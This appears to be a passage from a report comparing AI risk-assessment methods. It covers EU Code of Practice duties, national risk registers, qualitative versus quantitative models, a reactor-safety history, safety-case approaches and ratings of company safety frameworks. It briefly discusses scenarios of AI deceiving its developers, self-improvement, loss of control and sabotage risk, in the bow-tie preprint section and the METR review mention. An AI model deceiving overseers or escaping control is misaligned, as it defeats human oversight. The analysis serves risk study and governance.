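OpenAI has since returned to the subject because of European rules. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, shows how the company meets Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, and names harmful manipulation among the risks. The Code's safety and security chapter, from July 2025, requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A slow harm could therefore qualify, but the company is the first to judge whether it does.

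For each systemic risk, the company carries out these steps:

1. It writes scenarios, and decides how many it needs and how detailed they should be.
2. It gathers evidence from the literature, past incidents and tests of the model.
3. It models how the risk could lead to harm, building on the scenarios.
4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
5. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it set in advance.

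The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A company can use a range of probabilities and an amount of damage in euros, a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word such as "moderate". Because people interpret such words so differently, two companies could comply with this step and still produce estimates that nobody can compare.

The acceptance criteria must include measurable risk tiers, with at least one that the model hasn't reached. Companies mostly define the tiers by capabilities, much as in their own frameworks, though they may add estimates of risk. Companies must also leave a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model. The company still sets its own limit, which Caputo and colleagues argue against.

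Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to check this work. It can demand documents, test models and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act's underlying duties still apply to it.

### National and global risk assessments

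Governments also use scenarios to compare AI with unrelated dangers. For each threat in the UK's National Risk Register, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst plausible version of that threat, excluding highly unlikely variations. In the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. Officials then rate each scenario's likelihood and several kinds of impact, including deaths and cost.

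The register's scale suits national emergency planning better than assessing global catastrophes. Its highest band for deaths starts at about 1,000, so the worst hospital scenario would fall in the top band, whereas PRA for AI puts it in the third of six. The lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2%, so it can't distinguish the hospital scenario's 0.05% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

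In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticised the UK government for secrecy and for assessing risks only two years ahead, which made rare disasters easy to neglect. The government then extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards, consulted more outside experts, and published much more detail in the 2023 National Risk Register. In 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised planners for relying too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and recommended assessing a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. People assessing AI risk could make the same mistake if they prepared for only one scenario, such as a particular bioweapon attack.

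Since 2023, the government has also separated acute risks, which are sudden events, from chronic ones, which gradually weaken a country. It treats AI mainly as a chronic risk. Officials therefore don't have to invent a single AI disaster, but chronic risks aren't plotted on the matrix, so ministers can't use it to compare AI with a flood.

In 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by Henry Willis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, covers six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, and supervolcanoes. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large eruptions and impacts occur from the record of past events. There is no such record for AI, so the assessment relies on a qualitative account of how AI could do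 harm.

They describe AI largely as something that makes other dangers worse, for example by helping someone create a pandemic or by making nuclear war more likely. They also consider that it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people with little control over their future. Risks that worsen other risks are hard to record in a register with one line for each threat. If AI raises the chance of a pandemic, officials could record the increase under AI or under pandemics, but recording it under both would count it twice.

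## Qualitative scenarios compared with quantitative risk models

Most AI developers describe a risk with a phrase such as "very unlikely" or a category such as "high". Analysts who study reactors or spacecraft usually expect a calculated probability, and some think words are a poor basis for a serious decision.

### The case against words

Paté-Cornell objects that qualitative assessments often mix facts with preferences. Suppose a manager wants to keep the scan reader and calls the chance of a disaster "small". That could mean that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, or that the manager is willing to accept it. Paté-Cornell wants analysts to estimate the risk first and leave attitudes to risk to the decision-maker.

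She also argues that people can't rationally compare risks described only in words. A hospital group with $1 million to spend could pay for more second readings or for better protection against hackers. An assessment that rated both risks "serious" wouldn't help it choose between them.

She worries more about dependence between events. In the "perfect storm" off New England, three storms converged and did far more damage than they would have done one after another. Someone who judged each storm separately would have missed the danger. She thinks qualitative assessors often make this mistake because they settle for the most likely scenario. She accepts qualitative judgement when the right action is obvious, or when a surgeon or pilot has to act at once.

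These objections are strongest against risk ratings that consist only of adjectives, without numerical bounds or recorded reasons. PRA for AI already has numerical bounds and requires assessors to record their reasons. A written scenario can also describe dependence, which is the main subject of the hospital scenario. But it takes a calculation to find the size of the effect, such as a shared second opinion raising the share of missed clots from 4% to 20%.

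### The case against numbers

A numerical risk estimate can look more certain than the knowledge behind it. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, yet putting its probability at 3.7% implies that someone could distinguish that from 3.6%. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones. They also note that calculations often depend on convenient assumptions, such as treating every phishing attempt as an independent trial with the same chance of success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this calculation would underestimate their chance of eventually getting in.

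Outsiders can also check a written scenario. A radiologist who reads the hospital scenario might object that her department rereads every urgent scan, but she could not check a bare figure of 0.05% in this way.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue, by contrast, that qualitative assessments alone don't let experts pinpoint where they disagree, and they publish detailed estimates for that purpose. The superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's six premises support this view, because the figures showed where the large disagreements were. But people had to read one another's reasons to find out why they disagreed, so an estimate and its reasoning are easier to dispute when they are published together.

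### Estimates built on scenarios

Touzet and colleagues take a middle position and want analysts to build scenarios and estimate likelihood and harm together. Without scenarios, an estimate may miss many of the ways harm could happen, but scenarios alone don't help anyone compare safeguards. They criticize most work on AI for doing only one or the other, and single out PRA for AI as progress toward combining them.

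Risk can also be assessed at levels between a verbal description and a full calculation. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a six-level scale that Paté-Cornell published in 1996. It starts with identifying the hazard, then moves through the worst case, a plausible upper bound, a best estimate and a single risk curve to a family of risk curves, whose spread shows how far the experts disagree.

A review of five industries found that each combines probabilities with *deterministic* analysis, which sets aside how likely an accident is and usually tests whether a system would withstand it.

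| Industry | Deterministic part | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Emergency cooling must protect the core even if a large pipe breaks and a safety system fails too | Analysts estimate the frequency of thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Safety managers rate hazards by probability and severity |
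| Cybersecurity | Analysts score how severe a software flaw is, largely ignoring how likely anyone is to exploit it | Insurers want expected losses in money |
| Finance | Banks have to show that they would survive a set scenario, such as a severe recession | Banks estimate, for example, the loss they will exceed on only 5% of days |
| US Navy submarines | Builders must prove with tests and records that the hull stays watertight | Engineers use them selectively, for example for new batteries |

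A fixed requirement is useful when nobody trusts the probabilities. The Navy's programme excludes probabilistic assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. A health regulator could similarly require every hospital to show that it can read its urgent scans for a week with the AI system switched off. Inspectors could test this without knowing how likely a failure is.

Touzet and colleagues want safety guarantees for the worst AI risks, some of which they say must have a probability of zero. No engineer can promise that, and even the submarine programme aims only for "maximum reasonable assurance". Touzet and colleagues concede that developers can't yet give such guarantees, because nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail. They call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe, but that research won't help anyone make decisions about a model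 that exists now.

### From a cyberattack to a sum of money

Murray and colleagues, a team led by researchers at SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They combined types of attacker, target and method, then removed combinations that were unrealistic, near-duplicates or unlikely to change much with AI. They measure the risk of each remaining scenario as expected damage per year:

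damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They begin with a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. In one scenario, criminal groups attack small and medium-sized companies, steal and lock their data, and demand a ransom. The baseline has 10 groups, each making 200 attacks a year. An attack succeeds 6.4% of the time and costs the victim about $0.8 million:

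10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The 6.4% is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step of the attack.

Murray and colleagues then estimate how AI changes these inputs. They use two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, ranking the 40 tasks in each by difficulty and choosing five from each test. For each chosen task, experts assume that attackers have an AI system that can solve it and every easier task, then use the IDEA protocol to estimate the relevant inputs again, with a range for each. With ten inputs and five tasks, each expert makes 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

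Nine of the 43 invited experts took part, and they assessed only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, provided the estimates for all nine scenarios by simulating five experts. The table shows some of the model's estimates for the ransomware scenario, assuming attackers have the best AI available in October 2025.

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
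|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Chance of getting in | 18% | 66% | 93% |
| Size of the ransom | $0.19 million | $0.63 million | $1.14 million |
| Cost of recovery | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |

A *Monte Carlo simulation* combines ranges like these by drawing random values thousands of times. In each draw, the computer picks one expert, takes a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of yearly damage. Because each draw uses a single expert, that expert's pessimism about one step can carry over to the others. If the computer mixed experts within a draw, their errors would partly cancel and the result would look too certain.

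AI systems from October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. An AI system that could solve every task in both tests would raise it further. None of the four inputs explained most of the increase across all the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The language model argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But the reduction also came partly from how the model expressed uncertainty. For inputs without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as:

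average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could range from zero to $14 million, with an average of $3 million. If the language model's estimate has the same most likely value but a range of zero to $2 million, the average falls to $1 million. The model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, so expected damage could fall even when the most likely value hadn't changed.

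Human experts and the language model both assessed only one scenario. Their estimates of the chances of success were close, but the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the model's. The other eight results come from the model alone, with no expert estimates to compare them with. The experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

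### Which inputs are still judgement

The test scores are measurements, but the rest of the model depends heavily on judgement. Even the baseline damage estimate, which draws on survey data, required several choices. The average ransom payment for companies of this size was $106,000 in one survey. Murray and colleagues treated this as a median and multiplied it by the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey, which gave a mean of about $550,000. They then assumed that 30% of victims pay, although one survey suggested at least 56%. This gave $165,000 per attack, to which they added $650,000 for recovery. A payment rate of 56% would raise the ransom part to $308,000.

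They checked the baseline against other evidence. It implies that each ten-person group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per person before costs, which they consider plausible. Across all the criminals they think take part, the total is $600 million, while one estimate puts worldwide ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. These comparisons give the baseline some support, but no such check exists for the effect of AI.

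The link between a test score and a real attack rests entirely on judgement and is sometimes strained. The estimates of ransom size depend on Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, though Murray and colleagues say that ransoms probably have little to do with either test. They also assume that attackers can get round an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their defences in response.

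They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the model can help set priorities. That seems right, as long as nobody relies on its picture of "current" AI, which is now a year old. The companion paper on the method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), thanks Wisakanto as a reviewer, so there has been some contact between researchers working on the two approaches.

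### A 12.8% chance of losing control

A preprint from June 2026 applies a similar simulation to a much harder question, whether humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a *bow-tie* diagram, with causes on the left, the feared event in the middle and consequences on the right. Safeguards, called barriers, are marked on the lines between them.

There are six threats, including AI that improves itself, AI that deceives its developers, and deliberate misuse. Each threat has a starting probability, which the model multiplies by the chance that each barrier fails. For deception, the central values are:

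0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The six results add up to about 12.4%. Across 1,000 random draws, the median was 12.8%, and 90% of the draws fell between 11.3% and 14.4%. That range is narrow, given that informed people's estimates of AI catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude.

The simulation's range of results is narrow because it draws every input independently, so high values for some inputs offset low values for others. Setting every input to the bottom of its range gives 4%, and setting them all to the top gives 30%. The model also assumes that barriers fail independently. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the total would be about 38%. Paté-Cornell associates this mistake with qualitative assessment, but it can also occur in a quantitative model.

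The origin of the inputs is a bigger problem. They come from books, surveys and reports on AI risk, but according to the notes beside them, many of the figures do not appear in any source. For example, the model uses a 45% failure rate for techniques that are meant to prevent misalignment. This is based partly on Carlsmith's personal estimate of 40% for a different claim, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. The preprint then counts agreement with expert estimates in its favour, although such estimates were also among its inputs.

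The severity result also appears to contain an error. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if humans lose control, and concludes that safeguards would limit most of the harm. But its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central values give about 14, which is off the scale. The formula adds up six consequences that could all happen together, so the total isn't a severity rating.

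The diagram is still useful as a list of threats and safeguards that people can debate, and its public inputs make these checks possible. But the 12.8% figure adds little to what the experts had already guessed.

### A reactor study whose total nobody trusted

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, also combined a useful analysis with a doubtful overall risk estimate. According to Touzet and colleagues, it was the first study to apply probabilities systematically to reactor accidents. Its analysts used event trees and fault trees to trace how accidents could happen, and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

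In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method of the Reactor Safety Study, a US assessment of nuclear accident risk, but couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group also thought the study greatly understated its margins of error. In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

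Ten weeks later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A routine fault stopped the flow of water to the steam generators, and a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, although the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks, routine faults and human error mattered more. The Lewis group had complained that regulators weren't giving these enough attention.

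The study had identified the right kind of accident, although it hadn't predicted this one in detail and its analysts had examined two reactors of different designs. Acting on that finding didn't require believing the 1 in 20,000 estimate. Touzet and colleagues report that the industry used probabilistic methods much more after the accident.

The reactor analysts needed numerical estimates of how often each kind of leak would lead to a melted core before they could rank small leaks above large ones. An error that affects every scenario equally leaves their order unchanged, so a ranking can be right even when the total risk estimate is badly wrong. But the analysts had failure records for many valves and pumps, whereas AI assessors have little comparable data, so rankings of AI risks deserve less trust.

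### When each approach serves a decision better

Numbers are most useful when people can count the inputs and the decision depends on their size. Suppose the hospitals are deciding whether to pay for independent second readings. As before, 2 in 100 scans show a clot in an older woman, the system misses 20% of these, and a second doctor catches 80% of the ones it missed. If a second reading costs $20, finding one more clot costs:

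$20 / (0.02 × 0.2 × 0.8) = $6,250

The hospitals could measure all four inputs within a few months. They could then compare the result with the cost of other ways to save patients, without having to estimate the chance of 2,000 deaths.

A written scenario is more useful than a quantitative model when people don't yet know how a harm could happen, or when the sensible response is the same across a wide range of probabilities. Whether the chance of the worst scenario is 0.05% or 0.5%, the hospitals should track how many scans doctors reread, because tracking costs little and would show the danger developing. To know what to track, they need a description of how the harm could happen. A fixed requirement is even better than a scenario when the harm is intolerable and the safeguard can be tested directly.

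The hardest decisions are about expensive safeguards against a catastrophe with no precedent. A quantitative model can show which of these safeguards matter most under its assumptions, but the ranking may depend on how analysts drew the diagram. In the bow-tie model, better alignment techniques reduce the risk more than licensing does, partly because they appear under three threats and licensing under only one. Analysts should redraw the diagram and vary the inputs before they recommend spending based on the ranking. If the ranking keeps changing, decision-makers would do better to compare the written pathways and choose safeguards that block several of them.

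## Comparing one framework with another

Frameworks can be compared by the commitments in their documents, the problems their methods would detect, or the conclusions assessors reached about the same AI system. These comparisons can give different answers. A company can publish a detailed policy whose method would miss the hospital flaw, and two sound methods can give the same system different grades. Published ratings mostly compare documents, because outsiders can read those.

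### What the documents promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its policy never mentions the subject, and up to 100% if it covers the subject fully. Firm commitments, such as "we will", score higher than tentative ones, such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three dimensions, and two more checked the results. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

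Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company could score 54% by copying the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion.

The raters, all from SaferAI, describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark. The criteria come from an earlier paper that adapts risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, co-wrote both papers, so a low score partly measures how far a company is from SaferAI's own idea of a good policy. The raters disclose that SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third.

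For example, Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the 12 companies. It earned this by committing to develop threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, by mapping the causal pathways that could lead there, and by publishing the scenarios. It still fell far short of full marks, partly because of gaps that all 12 companies share. None publishes a probability or a severity for its scenarios, whereas assessors using PRA for AI must supply both for every scenario. None commits to updating its risk models with findings from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

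Scores like this can change a lot from one edition to the next. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet from July of that year, gives Meta 69% for risk modelling and xAI 1%. xAI published a final framework in August and later rose to 31%. Meta's fall could also reflect a change in its document, or the scorers may have become stricter. On the July sheet, risk modelling makes up 40% of its dimension and so 10% of the total. If the weights stayed the same, the fall lowered Meta's total by almost three points, more than its final lead over Google DeepMind.

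### Whether the ratings agree

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on more than their policies. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Seven outside experts give letter grades in the domains they know, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades. The safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, so the two organizations' ratings aren't fully independent.

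METR's survey checks each of the 12 policies for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. It doesn't rank the companies. The last column below shows the number of elements found.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks | Elements in METR's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 9 |
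| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 9 |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | 9 |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 6 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | 4 |

Six companies' policies contain all nine elements, yet Stelling and colleagues scored them between 18% and 34%. A policy can evidently contain every element and still be vague about most of them.

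Both ratings put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among the five companies they share. They differ on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which are only about a point apart in the SaferAI scores. Counting risk treatment twice would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, by 21.8% to 21%. Leaving out governance would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, by 33% to 29%. The scores are therefore decent evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI promise more than the other three, but poor evidence about which company is ahead within each close pair.

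The raters also read different versions of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version, which still contained a commitment to pause training if safeguards fell short. The institute's reviewers graded the policy after Anthropic had weakened that commitment. One reviewer wrote that this change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", but Anthropic still got the highest grade.

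The institute also gives companies credit for things other than a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− for safety frameworks without publishing one, because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing commitments. In another domain, one indicator is whether a company completed the institute's own survey. Overall rankings can change quickly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), from December, placed xAI slightly ahead of Meta, but by July 2026 Meta was fourth and xAI seventh.

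### What the companies say about their grades

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME in July 2025 that earlier editions of both ratings didn't account for all of the company's safety efforts. Campos said Google's SaferAI score was low because the company made few solid commitments in its policies, although it did some good safety research.

Both could be right. Stelling and colleagues exclude research papers and model cards because these may describe something a company did only once, while a framework is a standing commitment. They also wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish more. They accept that a company with good but undocumented practices will score too low, and that one that breaks its promises will score too high. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The institute's index, which uses a wider range of evidence,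 gives some support to Google DeepMind's objection. It places the company well ahead of Meta, though with only a C overall.

A more serious problem is that the SaferAI criteria reward companies for making a commitment, whether or not it is a good one. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse. Meta has since published an example of such a standard, for questions about biological weapons. That would probably raise Meta's score, even though a model under attack could give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions and still meet the standard.

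### What the methods would find

These ratings don't show which method is best at finding risks. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes risk management, a continuous process for handling all of an organisation's risks, from risk assessment, which identifies and evaluates the risks of a system. A developer's policy is mainly about management, while PRA for AI is a method of assessment. PRA for AI would probably score well on SaferAI's criteria for risk modelling and badly on those for governance, because it isn't a plan for running a company.

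One important way to compare frameworks is the safety case, the kind of structured argument OpenAI has introduced. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI usually argue that a model can't cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

The maker of the scan reader would need an argument about safeguards, perhaps that the system is safe enough because a second reading catches most of its mistakes. A reviewer could then ask for evidence that the readings are independent, and find that the same system often provides both. Missing evidence counts against the developer in a safety case, whereas in PRA for AI a scenario that nobody thought of leaves the risk level unchanged. But the developer still chooses the claims in a safety case, and an argument based on average accuracy might leave out older women.

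The next two tables compare safety cases with five other approaches. They describe procedures rather than test results, because nobody seems to have tried all six on one system.

| Approach | Where it starts | Slow societal harm | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI | A list of the system's aspects | Included among the impact domains | Risk levels and a log of scenarios |
| STPA | A diagram of who controls what | Included if the diagram covers people and institutions | Unsafe control actions and their causes |
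| Safety case | A claim that the system is safe enough | Included if the claim covers it | An argument with evidence |
| Developer policy | A few severe outcomes | Mostly left out | A decision on whether the model has reached a threshold |
| HUDERIA | The system's purpose, setting and likely effects on people | Included where it affects human rights, democracy or the rule of law | An assessment of those effects and a plan to reduce them |
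| Novelli and colleagues | A concrete use of the system | Included where it affects values the law protects | A risk category and a view on whether restrictions are proportionate |

| Approach | Where judgement matters most | Effort | What would show the result wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI | Choosing scenarios and grading them | From days to months, depending on the tier | Harm through a pathway nobody recorded, or too many "unlikely" events |
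| STPA | Deciding what belongs in the diagram | Grows with the number of control actions | An accident caused by an action that analysts considered safe |
| Safety case | Deciding whether the evidence supports the claims | Often large, since each claim needs evidence | Evidence against a claim that the argument needs |
| Developer policy | Setting the threshold in advance | From simple puzzles to simulated attacks | A model that passed turns out to have the dangerous ability |
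| HUDERIA | Judging how badly people's rights would suffer | Depends on an initial risk analysis | Affected people suffer a harm that the assessment missed |
| Novelli and colleagues | Weighing one value against another | Each use needs its own analysis | New facts can correct the risk grade, but not the weighing of values |

A framework's starting point strongly influences what assessors notice. In the hospital case, HUDERIA would direct them to unequal treatment, so they could find the flaw in a single hospital by asking whether older women get worse care. They might not ask what happens when 300 hospitals share the flaw. Analysts using STPA could find the misleading disagreement rate without knowing which patients the system assesses poorly. Assessors following the developer policies would probably find neither problem, because those policies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss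 of control.

Khlaaf raises a more basic objection to assessments of general-purpose models. Such a model has no defined conditions of use, so it has too many possible applications, and therefore too many risks, for anyone to evaluate. Khlaaf proposes defining an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions under which a system should work properly. Assessors then look for hazards within those conditions and for ways the system could leave them.

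For the scan reader, the conditions might include a doctor who independently rereads every scan. If doctors stopped rereading, the hospitals would be outside the domain and would know that the old assessment no longer applied. This is a clear advantage over an assessment that stays on file after its assumptions stop being true. Such a description is much harder to write for a chatbot with many uses. PRA for AI is meant for general-purpose systems and starts from their properties instead, which gives wider coverage but less detail about any one use.

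Khlaaf also thinks fault trees and similar techniques from hardware safety are unsuitable for AI. They were developed for parts that fail at random, whereas software failures are *systematic*, meaning that the cause remains until someone changes the design. The hospital flaw is systematic, so all 300 hospitals share it. Khlaaf's objection is strong against multiplying failure rates as if the hospitals were independent, but weaker against PRA for AI, whose assessors mostly use fault trees to work out how a harm could happen.

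The approaches also differ in how easily someone could prove a result wrong. If a developer decides that a model can't break into a well-defended network, an outsider can refute this by getting the model to do it. A 0.05% chance of 2,000 deaths is much harder to refute, because the disaster probably won't happen even if the true chance is ten times higher. To test estimates like this, assessors would have to look at many scenarios together. Suppose they gave 100 independent scenarios a 1% chance each, and five of them happened. If the estimates were right, there would be only about a 0.3% chance of five or more happening.

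That doesn't make the developer policies better overall, since an outsider can refute a claim about a model's abilities without learning how likely anyone is to use those abilities. The approaches can also support one another. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise benchmarks, safety cases, developer policies and red-teaming for testing selectively and leaving assumptions unstated, but they use benchmark and red-teaming results as evidence in PRA for AI. A safety case could likewise cite a PRA for AI assessment as evidence.

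### One scenario, two verdicts

Microsoft and OpenAI both use "high" and "critical" for dangerous capabilities, but define them differently. Suppose a model makes it much easier for someone with little scientific training to make and use a known biological weapon. According to the policy texts that METR quotes, this model would be "critical" under Microsoft's framework, because it significantly lowers the barriers for low-skilled people, but only "high" under version 2 of OpenAI's framework. It would be "critical" under OpenAI's framework if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

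Someone who saw only the two labels might think Microsoft had found the more dangerous model. The label also affects what the developer must do. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before releasing a "high" model, but during development of a "critical" one.

The two frameworks can also disagree in the other direction. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft gives its lowest rating to a model that only repeats publicly available information. If someone published a dangerous method online in 2025, a model that repeated it could be rated "low" by Microsoft and "high" by OpenAI.

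### Other obstacles to comparing results

The frameworks set different thresholds for severity. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's limit for misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On PRA for AI's scale, 100 deaths is level 2 and several thousand is level 3. The worst hospital scenario, with 2,000 deaths, exceeds xAI's number twentyfold but falls outside its policy, which counts only harm from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

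Differences in time frame cause a less visible problem. Experts estimated a 0.3% chance per year of a major human-caused epidemic, which is likelihood level 6 in PRA for AI. If that chance is constant and independent from year to year, it comes to about 1.5% over five years, which is level 7. For an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people, the risk level would rise from 6 to 7 even though the yearly estimate is the same. Capability thresholds usually have no time frame, because they describe what a model can do when tested.

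Assessors also make different assumptions about safeguards. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by what a model could do without safeguards, whereas Anthropic's risk reports estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The same model could therefore reach a critical level in one assessment and pose little risk in the other without either assessment being wrong.

Readers could correct for some of these differences if every company published its scenarios with the expected harm, probability, time period and assumed safeguards, but none of the 12 companies yet publishes probabilities for its scenarios. This information would help readers estimate the companies' combined risk as well as rank them. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in its memo on risk tiers (2025), society accepts risk from all the companies together, and nobody can combine a "high" from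 one company with a "very unlikely" from another.

No published study seems to apply two of the six approaches to the same AI system and compare the results. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but the review gave an outside opinion on that assessment rather than a new one under a different framework. METR's *Featured Research* also lists its evaluations of many companies' models, some done without the company's involvement. These evaluations can reveal abilities that a developer missed, but they don't test whether PRA for AI and a safety case would lead to the same conclusion.

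Some companies now have two frameworks. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI has one for European and Californian rules. If a company used the same staff and tests for both, we could learn little about either framework from agreement between the results. It would be better to assign each framework to a separate team, give both teams the same system, information and time frame, and have them state the harm in the same units. A medical product like the scan reader might be a better subject than a frontier model, because hospitals could later count the missed clots and see which team's estimate was closer.

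## Whether the assessments can be validated

If the hospital assessors give their worst scenario a 0.05% chance over five years, they will probably never find out whether they were right. People can instead check an assessment's reliability and validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which different assessors, or the same ones later, reach the same result. *Validity* is the degree to which the assessment captures the risk it claims to capture. If two teams give the scan reader risk levels of 3 and 7, at least one team is wrong, but both could still be wrong if they agreed on a 4. Agreement is therefore necessary for validity but doesn't prove it.

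| Check | In the hospital case | What a good result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Several teams assess the same scan reader | Whether they share a mistake |
| Completeness | Organisers plant known flaws and count how many the assessors find | Whether assessors would find a flaw nobody thought to plant |
| Intermediate steps | Assessors predict how many hospitals will drop second readings within a year | Whether the rarer, later steps are right |
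| Later events | Investigators compare old scenarios with accidents that have happened since | Whether the probabilities were right, unless there are many scenarios |

The most direct way to test a scenario's probability is to check the estimates for its intermediate steps. Suppose the assessors predict that 15 of the 300 hospitals will drop second readings within a year, and 60 do. The assessors then know which estimate to raise. But the steps that make a disaster rare often come last, and assessors may never get to observe them. If the estimates for two steps are accurate and the estimate for the third is a hundred times too low, the overall probability will also be a hundred times too low.

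Later events are informative mainly when something goes wrong. Suppose Alice gives an accident a 10% chance for the coming year and Bob gives it 0.1%. If the accident happens, the evidence favours Alice by 100 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours Bob by only 1.11 to 1 (0.999 divided by 0.9).

### Several teams, one site

Engineers have tested whether analysts agree by having several teams assess the same site. In the European ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven teams from six countries analysed one ammonia store. It had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, part of a pipeline, and loading and unloading areas for ships and trucks. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, one aim was to explain why analysts' results differ.

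Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report that the seven teams differed widely on how often accidents would happen and how much harm they would do. The teams differed even though they all had the same documents, could visit the site, and saw the answers to one another's questions. They had also agreed on common assumptions and left out any detailed analysis of management and human behaviour.

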